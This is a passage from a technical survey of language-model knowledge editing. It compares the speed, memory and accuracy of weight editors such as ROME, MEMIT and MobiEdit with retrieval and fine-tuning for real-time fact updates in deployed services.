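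MobiEdit reduces this problem by keeping the trial vector and the layer just before it in floating point, which accounts for 0.89% of the computation. The rest of the network runs on 8-bit or 16-bit integers. Lu and colleagues argue that loss differences tolerate rounding better than backpropagation does, because the variance of the estimate doesn't grow with the network's depth. But their formula treats the noise in the final loss as given, and they acknowledge that this noise builds up from layer to layer.

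Forward passes can also adapt a model without estimating gradients. *Efficient LLM Adaptation with Forward-Only Passes* (2026) searches for low-rank components to remove from the weights, using about the same resources as a standard forward pass. Removing components can adapt a model to a task, but it gives no direct way to insert a chosen fact.

### Early stopping and the prefix cache

MobiEdit shortens the search by checking the model's answer at regular intervals, for example every 20 steps, and stopping once the model gives the new answer with enough confidence. This reduced the average time by over 40%, since some facts need far fewer steps than others.

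MobiEdit also saves time on ROME's random prefixes, which are the same in every step. It computes their intermediate results once and reuses them, so each later step processes only the tokens of the fact itself. This made editing another 20% to 30% faster. With both measures, an edit took a little over a third as long as with the basic forward-only search.

In ROME's original design, this cache would be exact, because the weights stay frozen and the trial vector can't affect earlier tokens. But Lu and colleagues found that the cached results gradually diverged from newly computed ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 in the deepest layers. Their program apparently changes some weights during the search. It recomputes the cache when the loss stops falling, and they saw no harm to the edits.

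### What do 46 GB and 25.5 minutes refer to?

Lu and colleagues report that MobiEdit needs 6.2 GB of memory and ROME needs 46 GB. They ran ROME in llm.c, a training program that they acknowledge lacks memory optimisation. Full fine-tuning with Adam would also take 46 GB (in binary gigabytes), at 16 bytes for each of the model's 3.09 billion weights. The ROME baseline may therefore have stored gradients and optimiser state for every weight, which ROME doesn't need.

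A better implementation of ROME would need much less memory, around 8 GB in 16-bit precision, with 6.2 GB for the weights, roughly 1.5 GB for the activations of about 500 tokens and 0.5 GB for the covariance matrix. Most of MobiEdit's apparent sevenfold saving therefore comes from the choice of baseline. Much of the remaining saving over an efficient ROME probably comes from storing weights as 8-bit integers.

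The paper's figure of 25.5 minutes is for a single edit. It matches the average time for one zsRE fact on three phones (1,903, 1,478 and 1,212 seconds). ROME took 67 minutes on average on the same phones' ordinary processors, 2.6 times as long. The baseline times are probably partly estimates, because ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit have identical times to a hundredth of a second, and phones with 16 or 24 GB of memory couldn't have held a 46 GB program.

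The energy figures aren't reliable in absolute terms. The text gives 0.018 kilojoules per edit, but the tables give 0.018 joules. Even the larger value averages 12 milliwatts over 25 minutes, far too little for a phone doing heavy computation.

MobiEdit also had a lower edit success score of 80.1, or 13.9 points below MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Lu and colleagues attribute this to changing one layer instead of several, but they also list lower success than gradient-based methods as a general limitation, especially for difficult facts.

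### Backpropagation on a phone's NPU

Phone NPUs can do the most computationally demanding part of a backward pass, as Zheng, Cheng and colleagues showed in *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (October 2026). MobiEdit assumes that they can't run backward passes. An NPU's software normally offers only forward products such as $Wu$, but backpropagation through frozen weights also needs $W^\top\delta$, which uses the transpose of the same weights. Zheng and colleagues wrote routines that compute this product from the weights already loaded for normal use, without storing a transposed copy. The phone's ordinary processor handles the rest of the training.

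Numerical precision was the main difficulty. In a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters, storing all the frozen weights in 8-bit caused an 18.8% error in the gradients, and 4-bit weights raised the error to 98%. Most of the 8-bit error came from the model's recurrent layers, and keeping those in 16-bit reduced the error to 9.6%. The system also rescales each row of the gradient so that small values don't vanish and large ones don't overflow.

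Training this model on 1.48 million tokens took between 7.8 and 9 hours on two recent phones with external coolers. The weights took up 4.7 GB, and the training program used up to 4.6 GB more. Without a cooler, one phone had to pause repeatedly and ran at about half speed.

Zheng and colleagues also compared backpropagation with MeZO, a forward-only training method, on a task where the model assigns tags to films. Across three models, the best accuracy with MeZO was 34.8% to 37.9%, only slightly above the untrained models, while backpropagation on the phone reached 57.5% to 61.1%. The gap would probably be smaller for ROME, which needs the gradient of only one vector, because MeZO had to estimate gradients for all the adapter's weights.

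Zheng and colleagues trained LoRA adapters rather than editing facts, but ROME's search needs the same product, $W^\top\delta$. Their system trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters at 72.9 tokens per second on a cooled phone with a Snapdragon 8 Elite chip. At that speed, a ROME search of 10,500 tokens (20 steps of 525 tokens each) would take about two and a half minutes. MobiEdit needed 20 minutes on a phone with the same chip.

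## Why do these costs limit real-time updating?

Real-time updating requires that each fact take effect soon enough and that the editor keep up with the rate at which facts arrive. The acceptable delay depends on the fact. A change of prime minister can probably wait a few minutes, but the status of a customer's order has to be right the next time someone asks. For facts about the world, even the older editors are usually fast enough. The harder problems are getting an edit into a running service and keeping the model working after many edits.

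### How many facts can one GPU handle?

ROME took 4.4 seconds per edit on GPT-J, so one GPU can make at most

$$\frac{86{,}400}{4.4} \approx 19{,}600$$

edits a day, or about 818 an hour. If 1,000 facts arrive every hour, the backlog grows by 182 an hour. After a day, about 4,400 facts are waiting, and the newest won't take effect for more than five hours. A second GPU wouldn't help much, because each ROME edit starts from the weights that the previous one produced.

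Facts can also queue below that limit because they arrive unevenly. If they arrive at random and each edit takes $s$ seconds, queueing theory gives an average wait of

$$\frac{\rho\,s}{2(1-\rho)}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of capacity in use. For ROME, this is about 2 seconds at 50% of capacity, 20 seconds at 90% and 3.6 minutes at 99%. News often comes in larger bursts. The 2022 election results that Meng and colleagues wrote into GPT-J with MEMIT covered 506 offices, and ROME would need 37 minutes to work through that many.

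Wikidata, the public database of facts, gives an idea of the normal rate of updates. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) compared successive copies of it from February to July 2024 and filtered the changes into a dataset called WikiBigEdit. The dataset has 506,035 question-answer pairs, or about 140 per hour. The busiest of its eight intervals averaged 210 per hour, a quarter of ROME's capacity. These counts omit many changes that the filters removed, such as those with more than one valid answer, but they also include many old facts that nobody needs within minutes.

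Slower editors have less spare capacity. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025), a study of edits that correct outdated programming advice, measured 7.6 seconds per edit for ROME and 21.2 for PMET on models with about 3 billion parameters. At that speed, PMET could make about 170 edits an hour, which is above WikiBigEdit's average rate but below its peak rate.

### Batches raise throughput but delay each fact

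MEMIT can share its linear solves among all the facts in a batch. The table estimates the effect of this sharing for GPT-J on an A100, using timings from Liu and colleagues and a minimum of 1.8 seconds for one set of solves. It assumes 140 facts arrive per hour.

| Facts per batch | Capacity per hour | Average wait for the batch to fill | Time to write the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750 | None | 5 seconds |
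| 100 | 1,200 | 21 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 10,000 | 1,200 | 36 hours | 8.3 hours |

Batches of 100 edits provide nearly all the speed gain from batching. Larger batches can still be worthwhile because they change the weights less often, and a model edited with MEMIT degrades much less after one large batch than after many small updates.

An operator can shorten the delay by running the search for each fact as soon as the fact arrives and storing the target vector. Only the insertion then has to wait for the batch, and it took an eighth of the total time in the 10,000-edit test by Meng and colleagues. However, a stored target may be slightly out of date if another batch changes the model first.

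### Getting an edit into a running service

Once the editor returns the new weights, a company still has to get them into the system that answers its users. The main obstacles follow from how such systems work, though there seem to be few measurements of these obstacles.

A server normally fills its GPU memory with the model's weights and a cache of attention states, so it has little room for an edit. Solving for MEMIT's update needs 7.5 GB for GPT-J, enough to hold the cached states of about 16,000 tokens of users' text in 16-bit precision. The operator can reserve that memory and serve fewer users at once, or make the edit on another GPU with a second copy of the model. The second copy is safer because MEMIT changes six matrices in turn, and the server would otherwise use a half-edited model to answer any question that arrived between changes.

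Many services also quantise their models, storing each weight in 8 or even 4 bits. Rounding can then erase a small edit. One solution is to edit a more precise master copy and quantise it again. Another is to leave the quantised matrix $W$ unchanged, compute the effect of a rank-one edit separately and add it to $Wk$. For one GPT-J matrix, this takes 20,480 extra multiplications per token, compared with 67 million for $Wk$. Each new edit adds another 20,480, so after about 3,300 edits the separate factors are as large as the matrix.

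When a large model is split across GPUs, computing an edit is harder than applying it. To apply the edit, a GPU that holds the part of the down-projection matrix for some of the key's entries needs only the matching part of $b$ and the whole of $a$. But computing $b$ requires the full key and a covariance matrix that relates every pair of entries.

A large service runs many copies of the model, called replicas, and they all need the same edit. Otherwise, the answer to a question depends on which replica receives it. Computing the edit once and distributing the result is better than running a separate search on every replica, since different random prefixes would give slightly different weights.

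Distributing a small edit requires little data. A rank-one change to a GPT-J matrix takes 41 KB in 16-bit precision, compared with 134 MB for the full matrix. A MEMIT batch of 100 facts takes about 25 MB when sent as low-rank factors for all six layers. For a batch of 10,000, factors save no space, so the operator has to send all six matrices, or 0.8 GB per replica. This takes less than a second over a 10-gigabit network connection, whereas computing the edit takes hours.

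### Cached states from the old weights

When a model reads a prompt, the server caches each token's attention keys and values so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. An edit makes many of these keys and values out of date. If ROME edits layer 5 of GPT-J, those cached in layers 6 to 27 still come from the old weights, so a conversation that began before the edit may continue to reflect the old fact.

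*Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026) suggests how this could happen. In one experiment, the prompt contained an order's status and a rule that only pending orders could be cancelled. Li changed the status from "pending" to "shipped" but refreshed only the cached states of the status. The models still decided as if the order were pending, because they had already stored that conclusion in the cached states of later tokens. When a model reasoned step by step before answering, it could pick up the change. Li changed the prompt, not the weights, so this is only indirect evidence about model editing.

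The safe option is to clear the cache after every edit, but at 140 separate edits per hour the server would have to do so every 26 seconds. In a serving test by Li, a method that kept long prompts reusable raised the share of cached text from 1% to 98.5% and shortened the 90th-percentile time to the first word by a factor of 53 to 398. Clearing the cache occasionally would slow the server far less than losing it permanently, which is another reason to apply edits in batches.

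Weight edits are also unsuitable for facts that differ between users. Li used ROME to make Llama 3.1 8B treat one customer's order as shipped. The edit took 5.6 seconds, plus 11.6 seconds for the covariance matrix. The edited model then also treated every other customer's pending order as shipped, and half of its decisions in an unrelated test changed. Adding a one-line correction to the prompt took 0.114 seconds and didn't affect other customers.

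### Retrieval, prompts and external stores

The alternatives to weight editing make it quick to add a fact but require extra computation for each question. The simplest is to put every new fact in the prompt. In tests by Yao and colleagues, GPT-J answered 93% of reversed questions correctly with a prompting method called IKE, compared with 46% after a ROME edit. But IKE's specificity on CounterFact was only 36%, because the added text influenced answers about other subjects.

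The size of the context window limits how many facts this approach can handle. A WikiBigEdit question and its answer take about 14 tokens, so roughly 600 pairs would fill the 8,192-token window of Llama 3 8B. Retrieval avoids the problem by keeping the facts in a database and adding only the most relevant ones to each prompt. *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes a related method, LTE, which trains a model in advance to use retrieved edits when they are relevant and ignore them otherwise.

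SERAC, GRACE and WISE use more specialised stores. SERAC keeps a list of edits, and a classifier checks whether any of them applies to a question. If one does, a second, smaller model answers using that edit; otherwise, the original model answers. Yao and colleagues added ten edits to GPT-J with SERAC in 5 to 7 seconds, after more than 36 hours of training on three GPUs. SERAC scored at least 90% on efficacy but below 20% when a question used an alias, reversed the relation or required a further step of reasoning.

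The table compares the options. Its memory figures are estimates for a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 8B.

| Method | Storage for new facts | Extra work per question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight edit | None once merged | None | Damage builds up |
| Facts in the prompt | 1.8 MB of cached states per fact | Attending to every fact | Limited space |
| Retrieval | About 3 KB per fact, plus its text | A search and a longer prompt | The search can miss |
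| SERAC | The text of each edit, plus two small models | A classifier, sometimes a second model | Indirect questions |
| GRACE | About 33 KB per fact | Comparison with stored vectors | Rephrased questions |
| WISE | A copy of one matrix (117 MB) | A choice between two matrices | Later edits overwrite earlier ones |

MEMOIR, the editor by Wang and colleagues, must also record which of its 14,336 columns each edit used. At one bit per column, the records for 15,000 edits take 27 MB, so memory is unlikely to limit such a store.

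*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares AlphaEdit with a retrieval method called SCR on Llama 3.1 8B. AlphaEdit took 14.07 seconds to write a fact, while adding one to SCR's database took practically no time. Generating a 50-token answer then took 0.83 seconds with AlphaEdit and 1.75 seconds with SCR. After 1,000 zsRE edits, AlphaEdit's efficacy was 74.0% and SCR's was 84.8%. SCR used about 31 GB of GPU memory whether it stored 100 facts or 1,000.

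Combining AlphaEdit with retrieval didn't help. When Ren and colleagues added retrieval to the AlphaEdit model, efficacy was 85.3%, about the same as with retrieval alone. But the edited model scored only 29.5% on questions that required reasoning from the new fact or recognising an alias, compared with 46.3% for the unedited model with retrieval.

### WikiBigEdit

WikiBigEdit tests these alternatives on a realistic stream of changes. It includes direct questions, rephrased versions, and versions in the voice of a character such as a pirate. It also includes two-step questions that combine two changed facts, and questions about similar facts that should stay the same.

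Thede and colleagues found that ROME, its repaired version r-ROME and MEMIT all collapsed within the first few hundred updates to Llama 2 7B. At the average rate of 140 facts an hour, they would collapse within a few hours, even though all three can apply edits that quickly. WISE didn't collapse, but within 10,000 updates its accuracy had fallen back to that of the unedited model.

Retrieval and continued fine-tuning lasted through the whole dataset. The retrieval system stored each question with its answer and added the two closest matches to the prompt. For fine-tuning, the researchers trained LoRA adapters on one interval's facts at a time. In a second version, they merged the result after each interval, keeping 75% of the old weights and 25% of the new. These are the average accuracies for Llama 3 8B, in percent:

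| Method | New facts | Rephrased | In character | Two-step | Similar facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46.9 | 44.3 | 40.1 | 44.3 | 46.9 |
| Retrieval | 99.2 | 86.2 | 74.6 | 49.7 | 56.3 |
| LoRA | 62.8 | 56.3 | 46.7 | 43.2 | 46.0 |
| LoRA with merging | 64.8 | 59.8 | 55.7 | 47.7 | 58.2 |

The 99.2% for retrieval is unsurprising, since the database contains the exact test questions. Rephrased questions are a fairer test, and retrieval still leads on them by a wide margin. Its accuracy on older rephrased questions fell as the database filled with similar entries. It also did poorly on two-step questions, because the search found both necessary facts only about 10% of the time. Processing a question took up to twice as long as with the original model.

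Merged fine-tuning adds almost no time per question, but it wasn't real-time in this test because each round covered 10 to 31 days of changes, so a change could take weeks to reach the model. A service could use retrieval for recent facts and move them into the weights later, though Thede and colleagues did not test that combination.

The benchmark's conclusion about weight editing applies only to the editors it tested. UltraEdit and StableEdit later scored above 75% on the benchmark's questions with Mistral 7B. Merged fine-tuning scored 61.8% on the same model in the original study, although the scoring and the number of edits may differ.

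### When retrieval doesn't find the answer

Retrieval did much worse on a medical benchmark. Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026), in *MedKIT*, tested 283 new findings about cancer treatments, added in weekly batches, on five models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. Each finding states whether one treatment is better than another, worse or no different. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points:

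| Method | Original question | Rephrased | Treatments in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword retrieval | +11 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Continued fine-tuning | +49 | +36 | +19 |
| MEMOIR | +60 | +51 | +14 |

MEMIT gained 21 points on the original question, and AlphaEdit lost 9. The keyword search returned the right evidence in its top three results only about 40% of the time. Putting the right evidence directly in the prompt raised scores by 20 to 50 points on every type of task, including open-ended treatment recommendations, where no updating method helped.

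Much of the difference from WikiBigEdit probably comes from the search. WikiBigEdit's database contains short questions that closely resemble the test questions, while medical findings about similar drugs and conditions are easy to confuse. MEMOIR's lead also didn't last. In a separate retention test, its gain was 32 points smaller on earlier updates than on new ones.

### The case for changing the weights

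A weight edit adds nothing to the prompt and needs no search when a question arrives, which can save a lot of computation in a busy service. Ren and colleagues measured about 3.9 hours for 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, and found that retrieval adds 0.92 seconds to every short answer. The edits save as much time as they took after about 15,300 questions, which a service with a million questions a day receives in 22 minutes. UltraEdit would reach that point even sooner because its edits are much faster.

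The advantage is smaller for long answers. At the speed in that test, the unmodified model would take about 17 seconds to write 1,000 tokens. If most of retrieval's extra time goes to the search and to reading the longer prompt, retrieval would add only about 6% to that time.

The saving also depends on the edited model still working properly. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) measured how many questions per second models answered after many edits. Models damaged by editing often repeated themselves or produced long stretches of nonsense, so they took longer per question even though their weights were no larger.

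Edits can also fail in models that reason before they answer. After a sequence of zsRE edits to a reasoning version of Llama 8B, Ren and colleagues measured an efficacy of 46% for AlphaEdit and 90% for retrieval. One edit changed the father of Eteocles, a figure in Greek myth, to Dagobert. The edited model began with "Dagobert", then reasoned against it and answered Clovis I.
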